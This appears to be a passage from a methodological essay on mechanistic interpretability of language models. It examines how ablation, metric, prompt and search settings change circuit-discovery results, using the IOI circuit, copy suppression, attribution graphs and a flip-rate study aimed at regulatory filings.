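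The arithmetic in the table is correct and shows that a successful subspace patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. But a direction that the network does use may also contain a part that nothing reads, so finding such a part isn't enough to establish an illusion. The mismatch with the whole-activation patch seems to be stronger evidence for Makelov and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on their definition. Someone could still reply that other changes in the whole activation cancel the effect of the direction, but they should be able to identify those changes and patch them separately.

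Papers still disagreed about the result in 2026. Lin and Liu treat it as a diagnosed failure and name the assumption behind it "pathway exclusivity", while Ahmad and colleagues cite it as a contested claim. Either way, the result concerns directions found by a search, so it doesn't by itself undermine the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues built by intervening on whole heads.

It does show that checking an intervention only after its result contradicts the claim is a mistake, because the replacement values, the dormant pathways and the rest of the network's response affect the result whether or not it supports the claim.

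### Stories read from a substitute network

Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which "Dallas" leads to Texas and then to Austin, came from an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. Most of the graph's features belong to a substitute network that Anthropic trained to imitate Haiku, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

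Researchers build the substitute because individual neurons in the MLP layers usually respond to many unrelated things. They train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs from a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Putting these features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement's top token matched the original's about half the time.

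Matching the original network's output half the time is not enough for studying particular answers, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original network and add an error term for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the adjustment guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the features reach the answer in the same way as the original.

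Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a replacement could produce the right outputs by a different mechanism. They also note that the graphs take attention patterns as given and so don't show why a head attended where it did, that the error terms stand for computation nobody has interpreted, and that the graphs leave out features whose inactivity matters. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

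The main check is to intervene in the original network. The intervention that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" was one such check, and it succeeded. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed features in both the original network and its replacement and compared the effects. The replacement predicted the original's response reasonably well at first, but small errors built up as the disturbance passed through more layers. A claim about two features in neighbouring layers is therefore safer than one about a long chain of features.

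Suppose a graph of the substitute network shows feature A driving feature B, but suppressing A in the original network leaves B unchanged. The researcher can blame the substitute for getting the mechanism wrong, and may well be right, but the claim that A drives B then loses its main support. By contrast, if we set aside the name mover ablation that removed only 5%, we still have evidence from the attention patterns and the copying test, neither of which relied on the ablation.

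The claim that the substitute is to blame can be tested, because a better substitute should yield a different graph whose predictions hold in the original network. There is also reason to expect graphs to depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, a related tool that also breaks activations into features. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. If two substitutes trained on the same network lead to different explanations of how it handles a prompt, at least one of those explanations needs more support than its own graph.

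A more promising reply is that the substitute was right and the original network undid the intervention. Patrawala and colleagues' results make this plausible for some models. If each layer reverses part of what the last one wrote, a feature injected at one layer may be largely gone by the next. They suggest that this helps explain why researchers often have to amplify features enormously before the output changes. They also think it is a reason to prefer transcoders that span several layers, which can represent what one layer writes together with a later layer's correction. The reply is easy to test, because if it is right, the next layer's output should point against the injected feature, and more strongly as the injection grows. Patrawala and colleagues studied open models, not Claude, so the reply would need testing in Haiku before anyone used it to defend a claim about Haiku.

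### Heads that push against the right answer

Researchers don't have to blame the intervention for an odd result. The IOI circuit's two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), push against the right answer, so removing their direct influence raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues could have called this a side effect of the intervention, but they kept the heads in the circuit, even though their only explanation for them was the guess about hedging.

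McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a mechanism that applies far beyond the IOI task. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. Given "All's fair in love and", early components tend to predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the same mechanism suppresses the right answer.

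Before turning to text, they tested the two halves of this mechanism on the head's weights, and either test could have given a low figure. For 84.7% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. When they fed the head a prediction of a token, the head attended most to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

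McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression, and ran the model on ordinary web text. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is a much stronger claim than "head 10.7 contributes negatively to IOI", because it covers all kinds of text and gives a figure for how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. The other 23% is unexplained, and the researchers say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

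There was also fairly good evidence for the hedging idea. Removing the head's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect could be a by-product of suppressing copies rather than the reason training produced the head.

Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that began this line of work. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it less. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, this effect accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task. It is probably one reason so much of the logit difference remained when Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads.

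It does not explain the backup heads themselves. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the right name, and left the rest. If the backup heads depended on that part, they should have responded as though the name movers had been ablated. Most of them hardly changed, so they must be responding to something else that the name movers write.

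## When can the metric or the prompts be blamed?

An intervention can work as intended and still give a misleading result if the researcher chooses a bad metric to score it or bad prompts to run it on. Blaming the metric or the prompts is therefore sometimes fair, but both are very easy to change after a failed test.

### One intervention, three scores

Suppose a model is completing an IOI sentence and only three words have a realistic chance: "Mary", "John" and "the". The model turns logits into probabilities like this:

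P(Mary) = e^logit(Mary) / (e^logit(Mary) + e^logit(John) + e^logit(the))

Here are some invented logits for a normal run and for the ablation of two different heads.

| | Mary | John | the | Top answer | Logit difference | P(Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 10 | 2 | 5 | Mary | 8 | 99.3% |
| Head A ablated | 10 | 6 | 5 | Mary | 4 | 97.6% |
| Head B ablated | 4 | −4 | 5 | the | 8 | 26.9% |

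Ablating head A halves the logit difference, lowers the probability by less than two percentage points and leaves the top answer unchanged. The size of the effect therefore depends on the metric. Ablating head B, which raises the logits of both names equally, doesn't affect the logit difference, but the model stops answering with a name.

All three metrics are valid. The logit difference suits a claim about how the model chooses between the two names, and the top answer suits a claim about what the model outputs. "Head A contributes to IOI" doesn't specify a metric, so someone defending the claim can pick one after seeing the results from all three.

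Faithfulness scores have the same problem. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a "soft" score, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, and a "hard" score, which records whether both give the same top token. A circuit that produced the logits in the second row would have a soft score of 0.5 on the logit difference but a perfect hard score.

### Probability and logit difference in activation patching

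In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices matter in real networks. They altered a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, restored some activations from the original run, and scored how far this recovered the answer. One experiment examined a claim by Meng and colleagues (2022) that models recall a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". For GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda divided the effect of restoring MLP outputs at that token by the effect of restoring them at the subject's middle tokens.

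| How they altered the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

On the same prompts, the last token can matter more than four times as much as the middle ones or somewhat less than them.

On the IOI task, probability and logit difference mostly agreed. When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", both metrics detected the same number of heads in every class except the negative name movers, where probability missed head 11.10. The altered prompt had already reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring a head that suppresses that answer could lower it by at most 0.03. To count as detected, a negative head had to lower it by about 0.027, or 90% of what was left, but head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. Logit difference,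 which has no lower bound, detected the head.

If one negative head was missed because probability can't fall below zero, then pushing the probability closer to zero should hide the other negative head too. Zhang and Nanda tested this by replacing all the names with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Patching then detected neither negative head when they measured its effect by probability, but still detected both when they used the logit difference.

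They recommend the logit difference for this reason, and also because it ignores components like head B, which raise every name's logit. The second reason holds only if the claim is about choosing between names. A researcher making a claim about why the model answers with a name at all should be looking for head B.

### Correcting a metric or rescuing a claim

Changing the metric corrects an error when a researcher can show what was wrong with the old one without relying on the disappointing result. For example, the floor on probability could have been worked out from the 0.03 before any heads were tested. A researcher who adopts the logit difference to detect head 11.10 should also use it for factual recall, even though it weakens the claim about the last token there.

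Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, investigated a different complaint. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness score and the ideal score of 1. Most prompts from one template scored low, but one prompt scored as high as 20, which looks like a catastrophic failure of the circuit. They suspected the formula, which divides by the size of the full model's behaviour on that prompt. If changing the prompt shifts the full model's output by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, then

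unfaithfulness = |1 − 0.21 / 0.01| = 20

even though the two differ by just 0.20. In that case the worst scores should come from prompts on which the full model barely shows the behaviour, and the plain difference between circuit and model should not be unusually large there. Wu and colleagues found both patterns, and they held up well across three tasks and two models. The complaint is therefore a good defence against an extreme score on a single prompt, but it is no help to a circuit that scores badly where the model's behaviour is strong.

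Suppose a researcher predicts that ablating a circuit will at least halve the logit difference, but it falls by only 20%. Accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, so the researcher reports that the ablation "impairs the task". That is true, but the prediction failed, and the researcher had set no threshold for accuracy. Switching to accuracy is a rescue, because the logit difference has no known fault as a metric and the researcher would presumably have kept it if it had fallen by 60%. A researcher with a real reason to prefer accuracy can report the missed threshold, give the reason, and set a threshold for accuracy before running a new test.

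Readers often can't tell which of these happened. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) warns that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components rank as important, and notes that the field has no standard way to record such choices.

### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in the last layer of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a Quora dataset were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would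 have found a simple label that didn't fit the other two.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for themes in lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists held random sentences. Both annotators saw a theme in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of the random ones, so they were not simply imagining the themes. But neurons averaged 2.5 different themes across four datasets, and random directions in BERT's activations produced themes about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, each of which occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Nearby sentences in that space tend to resemble one another, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will have something in common.

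Someone who had labelled neuron 221 a song detector could blame the new prompts, since Wikipedia has few questions about the meaning of songs. This excuse is easy to test by pooling all the datasets. If it is right, song questions should still activate the neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets across all the neurons, and the ranges overlapped in 38% of comparisons. In those cases, the top sentences from one dataset activated the neuron about as strongly as those from the other, which would make the excuse hard to defend.

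Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That is more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one dataset would not hold in all the others.

### The IOI circuit on prompts with two repeated names

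Wang and colleagues tested only the full model when they added a sentence that repeated "Mary". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts. One set inserted "Mary was happy" just before John's gift, and another mentioned Mary a third time. Read strictly, the published algorithm removes every repeated name, so it has no name left to output on either set. If it removed only the most repeated name instead, it would wrongly answer "John" on the second set.

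| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit chose the right name almost every time and did better than the full model, so it did not fail in the way the algorithm implies. Anyone who measured only accuracy would have recorded a success. But a circuit is supposed to reproduce the full model, and a faithfulness of 2.59 is further from the ideal of 1 than a score of zero would be.

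Nainani and colleagues blame the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace everything outside it with averages. The published circuit lets the duplicate token heads receive information from only one position, the second "John". This works on ordinary prompts, where no other name is repeated. The new prompts also repeat "Mary", but the isolated circuit loses that information, so it always avoids "John". They call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the subject's second mention. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it favoured "John" by more than two to one.

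If this explanation is right, restoring the missing paths from the second "Mary" should make the circuit worse at the task and more like the model. Adding 10 connections had this effect, lowering the circuit's logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For the prompts with three mentions, adding 20 connections brought the circuit to just under 80% of the model's score. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference.

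Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". This is true of its heads, since the circuits they found for the new prompts used the same 26. The published list of connections did not generalise, because they had to add 10 or 20 connections to it. The algorithm didn't generalise either, because it doesn't specify which name to avoid when both are repeated. They found that head 2.2 usually attends to whichever name came first and that the model does better when that name is the right answer, but they left the details for later work. The same results therefore support both "the IOI circuit generalises" and "the IOI circuit fails on new prompts", depending on whether "circuit" means the heads, their connections or the algorithm.

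### Names, letters and other rewordings

The most informative recent test of shifted prompts comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing such things as word order, the number of names or the kind of label. They used an automatic method to find a separate circuit for each variant, then tested each circuit on the other variants of the same kind. They compared each transferred circuit with the one found on the target variant, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain.

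Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The clearest failure, which occurred in both directions in all three models, was on the IOI task when letters replaced the names, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store". The table gives faithfulness in percent.

| Model | Letter prompts: names circuit | Letter prompts: letters circuit | Name prompts: letters circuit | Name prompts: names circuit |
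|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 56 | 83 | 60 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 92 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 84 | 66 | 93 |

All three models answered at least 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly, so a defender of a single IOI circuit would be wrong to say that the prompts are too hard for the models.

Blaming the search method is more plausible. For GPT-2 small, a circuit found on one word order scored 89% on prompts with an extra sentence, while the circuit found on those prompts scored only 56%, so the search was missing useful connections. But the failure is not specific to that method, because it also appeared when Rai and colleagues ran a slower search that ablates each connection directly. On letter prompts, the names circuit then scored 62% and the letters circuit 90%. On name prompts, the letters circuit scored 65% and the names circuit 94%.

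The difference between the two GPT-2 small circuits doesn't show that the network handles names and letters in entirely different ways. The circuits had an overlap of 0.30, where 1 means identical connections. Random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03, and even two circuits found on separate halves of the same prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

A researcher can't assume that a circuit will survive rewording, or that it won't. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. Results for subject–verb agreement are mixed. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for different sentence templates fell into two groups with almost no connections in common. By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that worked about as well across most templates as within them. Patching it moved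 the model's preference 82% of the way to the target with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. The exception was the template with the simplest sentences, whose activations did not transfer well to the others.

### Retreating to the original prompts

If a circuit fails on letter prompts, a researcher can say that the claim was only about names. This isn't a retreat if the paper stated that limit from the start. Wang and colleagues described their templates, so it would be unfair to treat every failure on a new sentence type as a refutation of their measurements. But it is fair to object if people cite the result as "the IOI circuit" and then narrow it to "the circuit for 15 templates" when someone tests it.

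Narrowing a claim is honest if the new boundary could be wrong. "The circuit works when only one name is repeated" is narrower than the original claim, but it covers many sentences that nobody has tried, and anyone can tell which ones without running the circuit. It also fits the explanation of why the published circuit failed on the other sentences. "The circuit works on the prompts we used" may accurately describe an experiment, but it covers no new prompts, so the only thing left to test is whether the experiment can be repeated.

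Narrowing a claim can also remove the tests that would distinguish two explanations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to males. On the original data, both explanations predict the same activations. If the researcher limits the claim to that data, no result can show whether the model is biased.

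A task's boundary is harder to judge when the circuit defines it. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as "the collection of samples that engage the same circuit", which is reasonable because a network may not divide up its work as people do. But if we decide whether a prompt engages the circuit by checking whether the circuit works on it, every prompt on which the circuit fails falls outside the task, and the claim can't be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to determine which templates belong together.

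Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each one, then found a circuit for each group and tested it on new prompts, with random groups as a control. In all seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the method put the two variants in different groups. The groups' circuits clearly divided the variants between them in four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Such groups are reasonable hypotheses about a circuit's scope, but they don't yet establish it.

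A narrow claim is also less useful to anyone who wants to control a model. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another to make the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. It may be correct to defend the original claim by saying that the second prompt is outside the circuit's scope, but that defence would be little help if the behaviour were dangerous.

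A researcher can also keep the broad claim and change the circuit, by adding the failed prompts to the search and running it again. The new circuit may pass on both the old prompts and the new ones but be two circuits joined together. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit found on addition alone had scored −0.17 on the boxes. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the circuits found on each task separately, and 28% were common to both. The effect was common, though it did not appear in every pair of tasks with every search method. To check for it, the researcher can search on each set of prompts separately and test each circuit on the other set.

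## How far do results move when only the test settings change?

A researcher who blames a bad result on the ablation, the metric or the prompts is blaming a choice that another researcher could reasonably have made differently. Zhang and Nanda had shown that these choices can change the results of activation patching. Miller and colleagues measured how a wider range of choices affects the faithfulness scores of whole circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. When they tested the IOI circuit with other reasonable methods, its faithfulness score of 87% could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that it scores the wrong name higher.

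### The IOI circuit under other settings

One choice is whether to ablate whole heads or connections. Ablating a head changes what it sends to every later component, while ablating a connection changes what it sends to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but scored it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The version of the test closest to the published hypothesis, which ablates connections and treats each position in the sentence separately, gave a median score well over 100%.

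This choice has no standard correction, because a finer test can also lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five small models and found a core of connections that recurred across their circuits. The core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the selected connections.

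Other details of the test also changed the IOI score. It was lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from a single other prompt instead of an average, and lower again when they ablated at every position in the sentence. When they used an average, the score rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged. It was also higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first, as in the "John and Mary" example.

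Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives

faithfulness = (3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100%

Scoring each prompt before averaging gives 75% and 200%, for a mean of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged before scoring, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they scored each prompt first.

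In this example, the circuit scores 100% overall even though it matches the model on neither prompt. The real circuit's scores also vary between prompts. The middle half of its scores on the IOI prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The near-zero division that Wu and colleagues identified probably explains the outliers, but it explains the spread among ordinary prompts less convincingly.

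### A compiled network with two correct circuits

Sometimes the claim determines which method is right. If it lists connections, for example, the test should ablate connections. But often the claim gives no reason to prefer one replacement value over another, and Miller and colleagues used a toy network to show that this choice can change which circuit is correct.

The network is a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from written code, so how it works is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A later attention head uses one of the network's connections only to get each character's position in the sequence, and those positions are the same for every input of a given length.

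Whether the connection is part of the circuit depends on the ablation used. If a researcher replaces the connection's activation with its value from another input, the positional information and the output stay the same, so the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero removes the positional information and the network fails, so the connection is part of the circuit.

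An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and used it to grade three automatic search methods, all of which used or approximated values from other inputs. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit that matched the methods' own ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. In this case it was right to blame the test, and anyone could confirm this by changing the reference circuit.

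Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation of GPT-2 small, the circuit has to account for why the model outputs a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with the same grammar assumes the model will output a name, so the circuit only has to account for how it picks which one. Someone who claims to have found "the circuit for IOI" without specifying an ablation hasn't said which of these tasks the circuit performs.

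Much larger models show the same dependence. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports two scores for each of twelve circuits from several model families. Under activation patching, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the scores ranged from 24% for IOI in Gemma-2-2B to 100% for IOI in Phi-2. A researcher who ran only the patching test would have had no reason to doubt the Gemma circuit.

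### When the search returns a different circuit

Settings also affect which circuit a researcher finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with EAP-IG, a fast search method that estimates the effect of each connection without ablating it. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, reran the search on each, and compared the resulting circuits by overlap (the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either).

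The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Generating new datasets or paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, about 0.8. These averages mix very different cases. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the overlap was 1.00, but the circuit was a single connection. For IOI in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits had about seven connections and disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable good circuits are. The most informative case is probably IOI in GPT-2 small, where the circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts and the overlap was 0.67.

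Part of this variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues also measured exactly how much each connection in GPT-2 small matters, by ablating connections one at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the average effect. In the fast estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation also adds noise.

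A better search method can reduce that noise. EAP-IG changes the input gradually from one prompt to another and gives each step equal weight. Wu and colleagues weighted each step by how far the activation moved, and their circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, and often more stable. A researcher who blames the search method for an unstable circuit can therefore run a better method and see whether the instability goes away.

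Changing the search settings had a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two ways of scoring connections for IOI gave circuits of six and nine connections with only one in common. Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once for a task in which GPT-2 small must name a year later than the one in the prompt. The resulting 330 circuits used only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections, so the searches were far from random, but just seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

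Méloux and colleagues note that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally correct, although earlier work had shown that small networks can contain several equally correct circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes searching under a family of settings and recording how often each connection appears. Stability may be easier to reach with coarser circuits. Those in *CircuitKIT*, which consist of whole components, had overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 when only the random seed changed.

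### One model, one task and 15,840 settings

An unstable list of connections might not matter if every version led to the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for conclusions that a company might have to file with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file the same statement if they chose different, equally defensible settings.

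Mahale tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task, publishing the analysis plan before the main experiment and taking every setting from a published implementation. The grid combined seven choices: the search objective, ablation, kind of altered prompt, metric, threshold, prompt variant and random seed. It originally had 18,480 combinations, but a library bug crashed every run that used one of the search objectives, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

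A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement with two parts. One part gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late), and the other gives its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two settings picked at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of settings that give a particular statement and N is the total number of settings. Suppose 100 settings produce three statements, 50 of them "early", 30 "late" and 20 "middle". Then

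flip rate = 1 − (50×49 + 30×29 + 20×19) / (100×99) = 1 − 3,700 / 9,900 ≈ 0.63

Half of the settings support the same statement, yet two analysts would disagree 63% of the time. The flip rate is highest when the settings are split evenly among the statements, at about 67% for three statements and 89% for nine.

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour is distributed and lies mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies mainly in late layers.

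Much of the conflict between these two statements, which Mahale calls contradictory, comes from circuit size. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and it must have been the early-layer one, because no other statement about large circuits was common enough. A circuit with nearly a third of the network's connections and one with ten connections could both be reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail. A regulator who received only the two statements could not know that.

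#### Fixing one setting at a time

Mahale recalculated the flip rate for analysts who agree on one choice in advance.

| What the analysts agree on | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed (which prompts they sample) | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
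| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

These figures help in judging excuses for conflicting statements. An analyst who blamed the conflict on the other analyst's sample of prompts would usually be wrong here, and one who blamed the metric would have a better case, but no single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. The last row is the strictest control because it compares only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers dominate.

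That 27.1% is an average, and the rate varies widely with circuit size. Circuits of the same size always led to the same statement when they had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, but between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs led to different statements when the circuits had 10 to 2,000 connections.

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random ones, so the search does find something real about the network. But discovered circuits agree more often than random ones only up to 200 connections. Larger random circuits involve nearly every component, so they nearly always lead to the same statement.

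#### A proposed rule for filing

Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement at tolerance α only if

share of settings that give the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

The statement fails even at the loosest tolerance considered, 20%, which requires 80% agreement, because the observed share was 41.1%. The simplest version, with only two possible statements, also falls short at 72.9%. Under the rule, a company would have to list the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. A regulator then wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct.

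The rule measures agreement rather than truth. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would get a perfect score because they all give the same statement. The score also depends on which settings are listed. Every setting counts equally, so a company could raise its score by leaving out settings that reduce agreement. The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting statements than for approving them.

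#### Limits of the grid

The experiment covers one model, one task and one software library. The 52% of settings that produced no acceptable circuit were unevenly distributed across metrics. Nearly every setting that used comprehensiveness (how much the model's performance drops without the circuit) produced an acceptable circuit, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) did. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for just over half of the statements instead of a quarter. Mahale had planned a replication on the similar-sized Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

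A third of the statements also came from circuits with only ten connections, which got about half of the prompts right. A critic could fairly say that no competent analyst would file a statement based on such a circuit, so the 73.2% probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. But the small circuits can't explain all of the disagreement, because statements from larger circuits disagreed at similar rates.

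### Could the different circuits be one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues object that circuits can look different but do the same thing. In their copying task, the model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and must output "D". They searched for circuits separately on rare and common words, using the same search settings, and found 75 circuits in all. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by as little as 0.37 on average in the largest model.

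Connections found for only one word-frequency band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. If the model used a different mechanism for rare words, the connections found only for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer in two ways, by copying from the prompt or by recalling from memory, and confirmed by ablation that the two relied on different components. In these transformers, connections specific to one way of answering did not help with the other.

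In a more extreme example, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that had as little in common as possible. Two of these circuits each had more than 1,100 connections and chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that either circuit is wrong, though it does count against calling one of them "the" circuit.

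If Mahale's searches were also picking among equivalent circuits, the flip rate would only reflect which one each search happened to return. Mahale replies that equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement happens by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The kappa for these pairs was 0.015.

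This reply is weaker than it looks. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues studied, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time, so unrelated errors alone would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. By Mahale's standard, those circuits may also be unrelated, even though they transferred well. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism could easily fail on different prompts. A transfer test would be more convincing, such as checking whether connections found only under the "early" settings also improve the circuits found under the "late" ones, but Mahale doesn't report one.

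Even if the objection is right, it protects only the idea that the network has one mechanism, not the claims about where that mechanism is. Makou and colleagues conclude that no one should treat a single discovered circuit as identifying the mechanism.

### When blaming the settings is fair

Since settings alone can move a score from below 0% to above 100%, a researcher who blames them for a failed test often has a plausible case. The best excuses identify the setting and explain how it produced the result. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. It scored 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, when they replaced the activations outside it with values from another prompt. But the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit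 did much better when they used averages as replacements.

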